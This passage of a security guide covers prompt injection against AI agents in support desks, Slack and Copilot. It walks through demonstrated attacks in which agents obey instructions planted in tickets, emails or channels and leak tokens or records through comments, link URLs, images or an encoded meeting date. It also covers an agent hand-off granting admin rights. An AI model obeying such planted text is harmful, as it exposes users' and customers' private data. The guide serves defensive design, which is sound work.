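Agentic Workflows also leave all writing to a separate job, so planted text can't get the agent to change the code directly. After the agent exits, other software checks the changes it requested, and only those that pass go ahead. The checks can limit the number of changes, for instance to three pull requests per run, and remove web addresses and recognisable credentials. A comment that passes can still contain private text, as in GitLost.

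### Short-lived tokens

A permanent publishing token works for anyone who has a copy. With npm's "trusted publishing", the release job instead proves its identity to npm and receives permission for that release. If Cline had used only this method in February, the thief would have had no old token to use.

Short-lived tokens don't help if the attacker's code is running inside the release job, because that job is allowed to publish. *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* (trackr.live) describes a cache attack in which altered versions of 42 packages carried valid provenance, a signed record of the job that built them. The records correctly identified the job but couldn't show that someone had tampered with its libraries.

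npm also offers staged publishing, which holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. An attacker would then have to take over the job and also get past the maintainer. InfoQ notes that both this and trusted publishing are optional and that adoption is uneven.

### Caches and levels of trust

On 26 June 2026, GitHub restricted the shared cache (*Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). When an outsider's event starts a job on the main branch, the job can now load files from the cache but can't save any. This blocks the route from Cline's sorting job to its nightly release.

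However, the restriction depends on what started the job, not on whose text the job reads. Suppose the example company has an agent summarise the day's bug reports every night. GitHub trusts scheduled jobs, so this one can still write to the cache even though the agent reads text from strangers. If the agent can run commands, it could alter files that a release job will later load. trackr.live warns about this kind of gap and adds that GitHub's audit log has no documented entry for saving to the cache, so the company might not find out how the files changed.

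GitHub says developers can now use a setting called `cache-mode` to restrict the cache for a single workflow or job. The example company should use it for the nightly summary and follow Khan's advice to build releases without a cache, which adds a few minutes to each one.

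## What is different about agents in Jira and support desks?

A support desk reads customers' tickets and answers them. If an agent works on the tickets, an attacker posing as a customer already meets two of the three conditions for data theft, because the attacker can write text the agent reads and can see its reply. Only the third condition, the agent's access to information the customer may not see, depends on how the company sets up the agent.

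Many companies run their support desks in Jira Service Management, a version of Atlassian's Jira, which tracks work as a list of tickets. Atlassian calls the people who answer tickets "agents", but we call them support workers here to distinguish them from AI agents.

### Who writes and reads a ticket

The Plugin People's *Commenting on Service Management issues using JEMH* (2019), a guide to a Jira add-on, sorts the people on a ticket into support workers, collaborators and customers. Collaborators are colleagues who help with a ticket, such as an engineer who knows the fault. Customers include the person who reported the problem, any participants on the request, and any organisation attached to it.

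| Part of the ticket | Who can write it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The customer who reports the problem | All customers on the ticket, support workers, collaborators |
| Public reply | Customers on the ticket, support workers | All customers on the ticket, support workers, collaborators |
| Internal note | Support workers, collaborators | Support workers, collaborators |

In two of these rows, the audience can be larger than it looks. A public reply to one person may also reach that person's colleagues if their organisation is on the ticket. Atlassian also lets a company set some service projects to "open", so that anyone who logs in to the company's Jira site can view and add internal notes. At the example company, that could be all 200 employees instead of the 15 support staff.

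In Jira, a public reply and an internal note are both comments, distinguished by one property. If software creates a comment through Jira's general programming interface, customers can see it by default, according to Atlassian's specification for the property, reproduced in pub.dev's *jsdPublic property*. Support staff get a safer default. According to Atlassian's *Reply-to a notification is added as internal comment*, the service desk treats a comment as internal except in a few cases, such as when it arrives through the customer portal or a support worker chooses to respond to the customer.

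Making a public comment internal afterwards may not help. Atlassian's *A Customer Notification was sent from an internal comment*, written for the self-hosted version, describes a support worker who posts a public comment by mistake and makes it internal after the customer has already been sent the notification.

### A reply that draws on other customers' tickets

Suppose a customer of the example company reports that an import fails. The agent searches old tickets, finds another customer with the same fault, and drafts a reply based on what worked. Call the new ticket A and the old one B. The secrecy rule requires everyone in the reply's audience to be entitled to read both tickets:

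Readers(A) ∩ Readers(B) = the 15 support staff

A public reply in ticket A breaks the rule because customer A can see it. An internal note in ticket A follows the rule, as long as only the 15 staff can read internal notes. The company's permission table treated each ticket as a single place, so an agent that had read two customers' tickets couldn't write in either one. If the table lists notes and replies separately, the agent can write internal notes.

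A support worker can then read the note, remove anything that identifies customer B, and send the rest. This is a declassification, and it takes some care because even a file name or an unusual order size may identify a company. For common problems, staff could write a help article once and publish it to all customers. An agent that reads only the published articles and ticket A can reply to customer A directly. However, staff have to write the articles, and there won't be one for a new fault.

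### Comments that always go to the customer

Internal notes are therefore the natural place for an agent's drafts, but agents connected through Atlassian's MCP server have had trouble creating these notes. In *MCP Server for JSM*, Dejan (2026) described building an agent to sort tickets and handle first responses. Every comment it wrote went to the customer as a public reply, with an email, so the customer would also have seen remarks meant for colleagues, such as "this looks like a known bug".

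A request on Atlassian's developer forum, *Claude MCP enhancement*, attributes this to the server's comment tool, which used Jira's general interface, while a true internal note requires a separate one for service desks. The tool had a setting to restrict a comment to a role or group of Jira users, but according to the request, comments appeared as public replies whatever the setting. A reply to Nowak's *MCP tool addCommentToJiraIssue cannot create or update public comments* adds that a comment restricted to one role still has the customer-visible property set to true, so an agent can't tell who can see a comment by checking that property alone.

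In June, Duong (2026) asked in *Atlassian MCP connector with Claude* what to do in the meantime. The advice was to have the model draft the note and a person post it. Atlassian's *Supported tools*, updated on 2 November, lists a renamed comment tool but does not mention a choice between internal and public comments. A company should test the tool on a dummy ticket before using it on a real one.

The same list shows which actions Atlassian considers risky. Tools that delete tickets or manage projects stay off until an administrator enables them, but the comment tool is grouped with the ordinary write tools. On a support desk, a comment can do more lasting harm than a deletion, because the customer keeps the emailed copy. According to Atlassian figures reported by TechInformed, writes make up nearly a third of its customers' agent operations through MCP, but the figures don't show how many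 of those writes reached outsiders.

### The outsider's ticket: Atlassian's MCP server

In June 2025, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025), in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, demonstrated the theft that this arrangement allows. They work for Cato Networks, a security company. Their configuration was an ordinary one:

- An outsider submitted a ticket through the service portal.
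- A support engineer used a Claude model, connected to Atlassian's MCP server, to process the ticket.
- The model's tool calls ran with the engineer's permissions.
- The model could write in the ticket.

The model followed instructions planted in the ticket. It collected internal data the outsider had no right to see and wrote it into the ticket, where the outsider could read it. The outsider never had access to the MCP server. Willison called the attack a classic example of the lethal trifecta.

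Waizel and colleagues also sketched an attack, which they didn't demonstrate, in which someone takes over a business partner's account and files a feature request. When a product manager has the model answer it, the model comments on every open Jira ticket with a link to a malicious page. This attack needs no private data, but it breaks the integrity rule because a partner who may only file requests ends up writing in the engineers' tickets.

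The demonstration shows that the attack can work, but Waizel and colleagues don't report a success rate or say whether the engineer had to approve the tool calls. They describe no fix by Atlassian and consider the problem not specific to one vendor. They recommend blocking or flagging calls that create, add or edit anything, which Cato's own product can do. Atlassian similarly advises customers to give the agent as little access as possible and have a person approve any action that changes data. Approval would help here if the engineer read the whole comment before it was posted. An engineer who asked only for a summary should be suspicious of any request to post a comment.

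An agent that reads a ticket may belong to someone outside support. In August 2025, Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs reported that text in a Jira ticket could take control of a developer's coding agent (Snyk Labs, 2025).

### The database behind the ticket: Supabase

Supabase provides databases to software developers, many of whom use them to store customer support messages. In mid-2025, the security company General Analysis showed how a support message could expose the rest of the database. In the setup Willison described in July, a developer asks Cursor, a coding agent, to list the latest support tickets. Cursor connects to the database through Supabase's MCP server, using an account called `service_role`.

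Supabase databases can use row-level security to limit which rows each account can see. A customer's account, for example, might see only that customer's messages. But Cursor connected as `service_role`, which is exempt from these rules, so it could read everything. Cursor followed instructions planted in a customer's message, read a private table of access tokens, and added the table's contents to the ticket as a new message, which the customer could open.

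Supabase objected in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that its MCP server doesn't bypass row-level security, but conceded that the server may run at a higher privilege, "as was this case". The customer's tokens are exposed either way. Supabase also reported no known cases of customers suffering a leak this way.

The company had already tried classifiers and wrapping query results in warnings to the model, which reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. It now relies more on configuration. A read-only mode prevents the agent from writing to the database, which would have stopped this attack because the agent could not have copied the tokens into the ticket. Planted text can still get a read-only agent to fetch private rows, which the agent could then leak through another tool, such as one that opens web pages.

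Supabase's main recommendation, still in its documentation, is never to connect an agent to production data, meaning the real data of a running service. This suits developers who are testing software, but a support agent is useless without real tickets. A support desk would do better with an account that can read only the tables holding support messages, which were all the developer's request needed.

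### An agent that recruits another

ServiceNow sells software that large companies use for internal support, and its Now Assist agents can work on tickets. If one agent can't complete a task, the software can look for another that can. In 2025, the security company AppOmni found that attackers could exploit this with planted text.

The researcher, Aaron Costello, set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One categorised and summarised tickets. The other could read, create and update many kinds of record. Costello then created an ordinary user who could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's, and filed one with planted instructions:

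1. The administrator had the first agent work on the ticket.
2. The agent read the instructions, which called for the contents of someone else's ticket.
3. It had no tool for this, so the software passed the task to the second agent.
4. The second agent read the other ticket and copied its description into the attacker's ticket.

ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email data out.

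Both agents ran with the administrator's rights, so the first gained no extra rights from the second. The first agent lacked tools, and a reviewer who judged it by its tools would have considered it harmless.

Three default settings allowed the hand-off. The language model supported it, the software had put both agents in the same team because they served the same channel, and each agent was marked as discoverable. ServiceNow confirmed that this was intended and clarified its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News in November that it was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". AppOmni, which sells monitoring software for such agents, recommends putting agents with different jobs in different teams and requiring human approval for any tool that changes records or sends email.

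### How two safe agents can be unsafe together

Agents don't need a hand-off feature to pass planted text along. They only need to share a place where one writes and the other reads. Suppose the example company has these two agents:

- A triage agent reads a customer's ticket and writes a summary in an internal note.
- A reply agent reads internal notes and the private repository, and answers the customer.

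The reply agent breaks the secrecy rule, but suppose the company made an exception because the agent's answers are useful and only employees write what it reads. Each agent then seems safe against a customer trying to steal data.

| | Can a customer write what it reads? | Can it read something closed to customers? | Can a customer see its output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage agent | Yes | No | No |
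| Reply agent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both together | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The reply agent's "No" under "Can a customer write what it reads?" is wrong once both agents are running. Customers can't write internal notes, but they can write tickets that shape the triage agent's notes. To account for this, the company can work out an extended list of writers for each place d:

Writers\*(d) = Writers(d) ∪ ⋃ Writers\*(s), over every source s of every agent that writes in d

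The procedure starts with a list of who can write to each place, taken from the permission settings. It then goes through the agents one at a time and expands the list for each place to include anyone who can write to the sources that feed it. It repeats this until no list grows. Here, customers join the list for internal notes in the first round, and the reply agent then meets all three conditions for theft. A direct message between agents, as in ServiceNow, counts as another place.

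The lethal trifecta and Meta's Rule of Two have the same weakness if a company checks one agent at a time, because both are tests for a bad combination inside a single agent. The secrecy rule still works when agents are checked separately. If one agent reads t and writes only where everyone may read t, and a second agent reads what the first wrote and writes only to people who may read it too, then everyone who sees the final output may read t. Biba's integrity rule also holds along a chain, and checking it would have caught the triage agent writing customers' text into the staff's notes. Neither guarantee holds once the company makes an exception, as it did for the reply agent, so for each exception the company has to check every agent upstream.

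### Whose identity the agent uses

The damage in all these cases depended on whose permissions the agent had. Atlassian's own agents, called Rovo, act for the person using them and can't return a page that person isn't allowed to open, according to Atlassian's *Rovo agent permissions and governance*. Atlassian's MCP server works the same way for outside agents. Atlassian's *Authentication and authorization* recommends that each user log in and approve the connection, and reserves API tokens (access tokens for programs) for agents that run unattended. In June 2026, the service desk tools worked only with a token. The November list allows both methods, so a company that set up its support agent earlier may be able to drop the token.

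ServiceNow agents similarly run by default as a "dynamic user", with the roles of whoever started them. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* also describes an "AI user", a separate account with fixed roles, for agents that need more access than the people who start them.

Under both companies' defaults, "the user" is the person who starts the agent. On a support desk, that person often isn't the one who wrote the ticket. In AppOmni's test, the permissions worked as documented, and the agents had an administrator's rights while following text written by an ordinary user.

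ServiceNow can narrow those rights through role masking. An administrator lists the roles an agent may use, and the agent gets only those that the person who started it also holds. According to ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio*, a workflow's mask reduces the roles first, the agent's mask reduces what is left, and a later step can't regain a role that an earlier one removed. A suitable mask would probably have kept Costello's agents from granting the administrator role. It might not have stopped them from copying the ticket, since an agent that manages records needs to read and write them.

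Masking doesn't apply to an AI user. If a workflow runs as one, ServiceNow decides whether it can use the next agent by checking the AI user's roles, not those of the person who started the workflow. An employee who isn't allowed to use the payroll agent could therefore reach it through such a workflow. ServiceNow offers this deliberately, and it may be fine for a workflow that does one fixed thing. But the workflow becomes a confused deputy if the employee's text can influence what the payroll agent looks up.

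### When nobody is there to lend an identity

Automations have no obvious user, so a Rovo agent in a Jira automation uses the permissions of the person who connected Rovo to it. Atlassian's *Rovo agent invoked by manual trigger/playbook* describes the result on one support desk, where an employee who couldn't open a certain page in Confluence, Atlassian's document store, started an automation on a ticket. The automation was set to act as the employee, but it posted a comment linking to the restricted page because the setting covered changes in Jira and not the agent's search of Confluence.

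Confluence still refused to open the page, so the leak was small, but a summary of the page in the same comment would have been worse. Zimmerman (2026), an administrator, raised this concern in *Discussing governance for Rovo agents within Automation flows*, since automations can put an agent's output into comments, fields and emails. Atlassian said the behaviour was intended because automations have to run when no user is present. It turned the bug report into a feature request and said it would soon introduce separate accounts for agents.

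### Requester, staff member or service account

| The agent runs as | What it can reach | The failure this invites |
|---|---|---|
| The requester, who wrote the ticket | What the requester could open anyway | Too little access for the job, so someone gives it a stronger account |
| The staff member who started it | Everything that person can open | A stranger's text directs a staff member's rights, as in the Cato and AppOmni tests |
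| A service account | The account's permissions, on every ticket | Everyone who can influence the agent shares one set of rights, as with Supabase |

An agent that runs with the requester's permissions can't give the requester any data they couldn't already read, provided that the company knows who the requester is. Otherwise, someone could forge the sender of an email and gain a customer's access. The agent also can't read internal notes or other customers' old tickets, which rules out much of what support staff want it for.

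Running as the staff member solves that, but it makes the records less clear. According to a request on Atlassian's issue tracker, Jira logs a Rovo agent's changes under the name of the person who invoked it, so an investigator can't tell which of them made a change. A service account would make this clear. It can also have the narrowest access of the three if it is built for one task, such as applying subject labels, but people tend to give it enough access for every task it might be used for. Jira's automations currently combine the drawbacks because they handle every ticket with one employee's full access, which presumably grows if that employee is promoted.

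An agent's permissions should depend on who will read its output. The example company should use separate agents for answering customers and for drafting internal notes from several customers' tickets. The first should run as the requester and shouldn't read the notes. The second can run with a support worker's masked permissions.

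## What is different about agents in Slack and internal search?

An internal search assistant answers employees' questions from the company's messages, documents and email. It normally runs with the permissions of the person asking, so an employee who can't open a file shouldn't get an answer drawn from it. This safeguard can fail if other people can read the answer, or if someone has planted text among the search results.

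### How permission-aware retrieval works

Most of these assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches for relevant text and adds it to the model's context before the model answers. In permission-aware retrieval, the search returns only what the person asking may see:

1. An employee asks a question, and the software identifies the employee from the login.
2. The search finds messages and files related to the question and drops any that the employee can't open.
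3. The software adds the best remaining results to the model's context.
4. The model writes an answer, usually with links to its sources.

The permission check has to come before the model receives any text. If the model received everything and had instructions to withhold the restricted parts, secrecy would depend on the model following those instructions.

Slack promises that its AI searches never return anything its regular search would not. Slack says its index stores each direct message with the participants' IDs, so the software can check access by comparing IDs. Microsoft makes a similar promise for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for Office documents and email. According to *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), Copilot uses only company data the employee already has permission to view.

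A language model is a poor substitute for this check. *ARBITER* (2025) tested models as a filter on top of ordinary role-based permissions, and they enforced the access rules with 85% accuracy on synthetic data. A 15% error rate might be tolerable in a second filter, but it is too high if the model is the only thing controlling access.

Permission-aware retrieval ensures that the person asking is in Readers(s) for every source s that the search returns. The secrecy rule requires the same of everyone in the answer's audience. The two requirements match only when the person asking is the only one who can see the answer.

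### A question in a 30-person channel

Suppose 30 employees of the example company share a private Slack channel for planning a product launch. In the channel, a manager asks the company's bot whether the launch date has changed. The answer is in a file that only six people may read. All six, including the manager, are in the channel.

| What the bot does | Who sees the answer | Cost |
|---|---|---|
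| Answers in the channel, using everything the manager may read | All 30 | 24 people see information from a file they may not open, and so can anyone who joins later |
| Answers the manager privately | The manager | The other 29 get no answer, although five of them are entitled to it |
| Answers in the channel, using only what all 30 may read | All 30 | The answer may be missing or out of date |

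Answering in the channel breaks the secrecy rule, even though the bot checked the manager's permissions correctly. A private answer follows the rule and gives the manager everything she is entitled to know. She can still share the date with the channel, but then a person who knows the project has made that decision. However, colleagues can't correct or build on a private answer, and several of them may ask the same question.

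Searching only what all 30 members may read also follows the rule, but it can produce a wrong answer. Suppose an old plan that everyone can open gives the launch date as March, and the restricted file moves it to June. The bot would answer "March", and colleagues who know the manager can open the newer file might assume the bot had checked it. Under every answer in the channel, the bot should state that it used only sources open to all members.

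This restriction tightens as a channel grows. If each of 30 members could read a random 95% of the company's documents, all of them could read only about 21% (0.95³⁰). Real permissions overlap much more because companies grant them to whole teams, but adding one member from another department could still make many useful files unavailable.

*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) argues for checking the permissions of everyone involved before any text reaches the model. Its main example is an assistant that drafts Alice's reply to an email from Bob. The assistant should use only documents that both may read, unless Alice agrees to an exception. If it sends replies without her review, it should make no exceptions.

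Alice's review of the finished draft isn't enough to prevent a leak. Bhatt and colleagues describe an attack in which Bob's email gets the assistant to look up a project's revenue and propose a meeting on a date that encodes the figure. Alice sees only a suggested date and approves the email. She would be more likely to stop the leak if the assistant asked her before opening the revenue file to reply to Bob, because she could judge that request without finding a code in the draft.

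Glean, which sells workplace search software, offers both public and private answers in Slack. According to Glean's *Manage permissions and security*, a Slack administrator can turn on Public Mode, which limits the bot's replies to material that is already public or that anyone in the company can search for. An employee can then select "Find more information" to get a private answer that includes restricted sources. The bot doesn't respond in channels that include people from outside the company, and customers can't change this.

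A bot that offers to answer privately should make that offer every time. If it made the offer only when a restricted file existed, the 24 other members could infer that someone had written something confidential about the launch date.

### Models trained on company documents

Some companies also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own documents. The model may then reveal what it learned without searching, so a permission check on the search wouldn't prevent this. Bhatt and colleagues apply the secrecy rule to the training data and let an employee use a model only if that employee may read every document used to fine-tune it.

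This creates a trade-off between how many people a model can serve and how many documents it can learn from. A model for all 200 employees at the example company could learn only from documents they may all read, which would exclude the private code. A model trained on that code could serve only the 40 engineers. Finding the combination of people and documents with the most permitted pairs is NP-complete, so no known method can solve every large case quickly.

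As a shortcut, Bhatt and colleagues take each access list the company has, collect every document that everyone on the list can read, and add anyone else who can read all of those documents. They keep the combination with the most person-document pairs. Microsoft offers an initial version in Copilot Tuning, its product for training models on company data. The shortcut suits companies where a few groups control access to most files, but it will find little to share where each file has its own list.

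### Planted text among the search results

Permission-aware retrieval checks who may read a document, but not how far to trust its author. A message in a public Slack channel passes the check for all 200 employees, so text planted there can reach any of them who asks about a related subject. An outsider's email passes the check for its recipient. In either case, the software then puts the planted text into the same context as the employee's private files.

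Slack AI had this weakness in August 2024. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes a test with this configuration:

- The attacker had an account in the company's Slack workspace and planted text in a public channel that nobody else had joined.
- The victim had stored an API key (a password for a program) in a private channel.
- Slack AI could search both channels for the victim and include links in its answers.

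When the victim asked for the key, Slack AI produced a link with the key in its URL. Clicking the link would have sent the key to the attacker's server. The answer cited only the victim's private channel as a source, which would have made the planted message hard to trace.

Slack at first judged the evidence insufficient and replied that all members of a workspace are meant to have search access to its public channels. That was true, but PromptArmor had shown that a person who could post in a public channel could steal data from a private one. PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack (2024) released a patch that day. Slack said the attack required very limited and specific circumstances, and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

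Slack has since added or documented several protections, including filtering of web addresses, checks on the format of answers and measures to reduce the risk of prompt injection. However, employees can still search public channels they haven't joined, so planted text can still appear in their results. According to Slack, its current assistant, Slackbot, can also search the web and connected services. This gives outsiders more places to plant text. Slackbot asks the user to confirm before it edits a shared document.

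EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) let an outsider attack Microsoft 365 Copilot without an account at the victim's company. The attacker sent an employee an email containing planted text, which Copilot could later retrieve alongside the employee's private email and files. The attack got past Copilot's classifiers for detecting such text. Willison reported in June 2025 that the attack sent the data out in the address of a link, and that Microsoft had fixed the flaw after the security company Aim Labs reported it in January. According to John, researchers called it the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent because the victim didn't have to click anything.

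GeminiJack was a similar flaw in Gemini Enterprise, Google's set of AI tools for companies, and in Vertex AI Search, a Google tool for building search systems. Noma, the company behind the GitLost test, found it in June 2025 and reported it to Google the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. Noma published its findings in December, after Google had patched the flaw. An attacker could plant text in a shared document, a calendar invitation or an email. An employee's routine search then triggered the attack, according to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*. The assistant's answer included an image, and the data was sent out in the image's address.

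| Case | Who could plant text | What data was in reach | How data got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI, 2024 | Anyone with an account in the workspace | The victim's private channels and direct messages | A link that the victim had to click |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Anyone who could email an employee | Data that Copilot could open for the employee | A web address in Copilot's answer |
| GeminiJack, 2025 | Anyone who could share a document or send an email or invitation | Emails, calendars and documents | An image that loaded automatically |

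In all three cases, the victim was entitled to read both the planted text and the stolen data, so even a perfect permission check would have allowed the access. Blocking links and images removes one way to send stolen data out, but researchers keep finding others. In June 2026, *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (OECD, 2026) described a flaw that let attackers steal emails and authentication codes through specially made links. The victim had to click once, according to *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026). The security company Varonis found the flaw, and Microsoft patched it.

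These four cases are researchers' demonstrations, not known thefts, but they are good evidence that an assistant shouldn't search untrusted text and private files together by default. A company can exclude outsiders' emails from the search, but then the assistant can't tell a salesperson what a customer asked for last week.

### Files shared too widely

The permission settings may be wrong. Employees share folders with the whole company to save time, create public links and forget them, or add a group to a site without checking who belongs to it. Permission-aware retrieval follows these settings, including the mistakes.

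John describes a comedy sketch about this, posted in December 2026. An employee named Brenda asks Copilot to help write her quarterly goals, and it suggests she plan around her job ending in February, based on a restructuring file marked "Don't Share". Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, told John that his firm had seen many real cases of agents revealing information to employees who should not have had access, but he gave no figures. Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot.

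Employees could already open these files, but few found them. The Slack message about medical treatment was similarly hard to find among months of other messages. Bargury says companies relied on the assumption that "adding enough friction would deter overly curious humans". A person spending one minute on each document would need about 100 eight-hour days to look through 50,000 of them. A search assistant removes that obstacle, so even an employee like Brenda, who wasn't looking for such files, can come across them.

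*Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot because it might expose confidential data. CoreView, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, ran the survey. The survey measures concern among security leaders, not how often Copilot exposes data.

Before turning on an assistant, the example company could search from an ordinary employee's account for words such as "salary" and "restructuring", and correct the permissions on anything it finds. This search will miss files with unexpected names, so the company should start with folders that everyone can open and ask each owner whether everyone should still have access. Removing the most sensitive folders from the assistant's search would give the company time to do this, although employees entitled to those folders would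 lose the assistant's help with them.

### Confidential emails that Copilot summarised anyway

Companies can also attach a sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", to a file or email and use data loss prevention (DLP) rules to keep Copilot from processing it. In early 2026, a bug caused Copilot Chat to summarise labelled emails in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders despite these rules. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* gives the bug's tracking number as CW1226324 and notes that inboxes were unaffected.

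TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* reports that the labels and rules were set up correctly and that a mistake in Microsoft's code caused the failure. Customers reported the problem on 21 January. Microsoft began releasing a fix in early February but hadn't finished by mid-month. It had not said how many organisations the bug affected.

Turner reported in *Microsoft Error Sees Confidential Emails Exposed to AI Tool Copilot* that Microsoft maintained the bug gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. A notice for health service staff in England also mentioned the bug. According to the news site Ada Derana, the health service told the BBC that the processed emails stayed with the people who created them and that no patient information was exposed.

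If so, the summaries didn't break the secrecy rule, because the only person who saw each one could already read the email. But while the bug lasted, these folders lost a protection that companies were relying on for other reasons. A company might block Copilot from confidential email so that planted text can't get Copilot to send that email out, or so that an employee doesn't paste a summary into a document with more readers.

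The bug also shows that a fixed software check can fail, though it is still easier to repair than a model's judgement, because Microsoft could correct the code for every customer and a company can test the check with a dummy email. A company should repeat that test after updates, since the settings looked correct throughout this failure.

A label can also fail to protect a file because nobody has connected it to a rule, since a name like "Highly Confidential" has no effect by itself. *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) advises administrators to check which usage rights the label grants and whether a DLP rule applies to Copilot.

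Labels are also useful for files that Copilot generates. *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026) reports that, since July 2026, each file gets the highest sensitivity label found in the data Copilot used to generate it. This resembles Denning's rule for combining classes, except that "highest" works only for ranked labels. Separate labels for engineers and support staff, for example, would have no ranking.

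### Current rules for Slack's search interface

Slack's Real-time Search API lets other companies' AI apps search Slack. The rules in Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API* start from the permissions of the person asking. To search private channels or direct messages, an app needs that person's access token, and both an administrator and the user must approve this. Slack (2026) separated these permissions by type of conversation, so a user can let an app search private channels but not direct messages. An app with only a bot token can search public channels, but only in response to a user's message.

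Slack then narrows the results according to where the user called the app:

| Where the user calls the app | What the search can return |
|---|---|
| A public channel | Public channels that the user can access |
| A private channel or group message | That conversation and the workspace's public channels |
| A channel shared with another company through Slack Connect | That channel only |
| A connected service outside Slack | Everything the user can access and has let the app search |

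In the 30-person channel, the search would therefore skip a file that the six people had shared only in their own private channel. Slack doesn't need to compare the access lists of all 30 members to do this. The simpler rule also skips some harmless material, such as messages in another private channel with the same 30 members.

The narrowing doesn't cover everything an app can do. After a search, an app may use other Slack functions to fetch a whole thread or a channel's recent messages. An app outside Slack can search the user's private conversations and then post in a channel. Slack tells developers to show messages only to people who could see them in Slack and to let users confirm before posting, so in these cases the secrecy rule depends on developers following those instructions.

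Apps may not store or copy anything they retrieve through the search interface or use it to train models. In 2025, Slack had already banned outside developers from indexing or permanently storing messages, according to The Letter Two's *Slack Opens Up Conversational Data to Power Smarter AI Agents* (2025). Glean now fetches Slack messages live for each question. Live searches use current permissions, whereas a separate copy might still contain deleted messages or let people search channels they no longer belong to. Live search is slower and covers less, though, because Slack's *assistant.search.context method* limits each user to about ten requests a minute, with at most 20 results each.

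Developers can accidentally break the storage rule. Slack advises them to save a running summary of each thread so that the agent doesn't have to reread it. If the summary included search results, storing it would seem to violate the rule's ban on copying. The summary could also carry private text into later answers, so developers should keep search results out of it.

Slack doesn't store answers from its own AI search. It keeps AI recaps for 90 days, but deletes them sooner if someone deletes the messages they used. If an automated workflow posts an AI summary of a public channel, the summary stays for as long as the company's retention settings allow.

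Guests can't use AI apps that rely on the search interface, but they may be in a channel where an employee asks the bot a question. Slack's guide doesn't describe any extra limits on what the bot can search in that case. Since guests can usually open only certain channels, the answer could show them information from public channels they can't open. A company should keep such bots out of channels with guests, or have them draw only on that channel's messages, as Slack's older Channel Expert agent did.

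### Current rules for Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft's main rule for Copilot is that the person asking must have permission to view the source. The rule also applies to files in folders and Teams channels shared with other companies, so a company has to check what access it has given outsiders there. Unlike an outside app using Slack's search interface, Copilot keeps a record of users' questions and its answers. Microsoft stores this record as the users' activity history, and companies can set how long to retain it.

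That history may contain passages from files whose permissions have since changed. If an employee asks about the launch file and later loses access to it, the old answer can still show her the date. A company that removes someone's access to a sensitive project should consider the answers Copilot has already given, as well as the files.

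## Which designs enforce the boundary, and what do they cost?

An agent that can't open private files can't leak them, even if an attacker fools the model completely. If one agent needs both private files and a public output channel, software outside the model has to decide which actions to allow. In tests, such software has stopped all or nearly all planted attacks, but agents running under it finish fewer ordinary tasks, in some tests less than half as many.

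### Fixed limits

The example company's public agent can't read private code, and its engineering agent can't publish it. These limits are fixed and don't depend on the model's judgement.

A design can block an agent's access to part of a data source instead of all of it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes a booking assistant that can see which times are free in a user's calendar but not the event descriptions, where other people could plant text. The user loses little, because the assistant needs only the free times.

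Other limits rule out more useful work. For example, the public agent can't read private code to find the cause of a crash. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. A company should still prefer fixed limits for any task an agent can do within them.

### The dual-model pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees text from outsiders. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them. If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the steps are:

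1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email.
2. The controller stores the email under the name `$VAR1` and gives the privileged model only the name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
4. The controller has the quarantined model write the summary and stores it as `$VAR2`.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

Only a quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email, so it can't carry out an order in the email to delete the user's mail. The privileged model, which can use tools, may see the quarantined model's answer only if it is in a form that can't carry an instruction, such as one category from a fixed list.

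Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. Its protection fails if a single programming mistake passes untrusted text to the privileged model, or if a user pastes a stranger's text into a request.

### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe this pattern and five related ones. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. The researchers doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models, so each pattern rules out some kinds of task.

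| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any data | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, which other software combines | Get a wrong answer about its own document |
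| Dual model | A privileged model plans, and a quarantined model reads | Change the values that the quarantined model returns |
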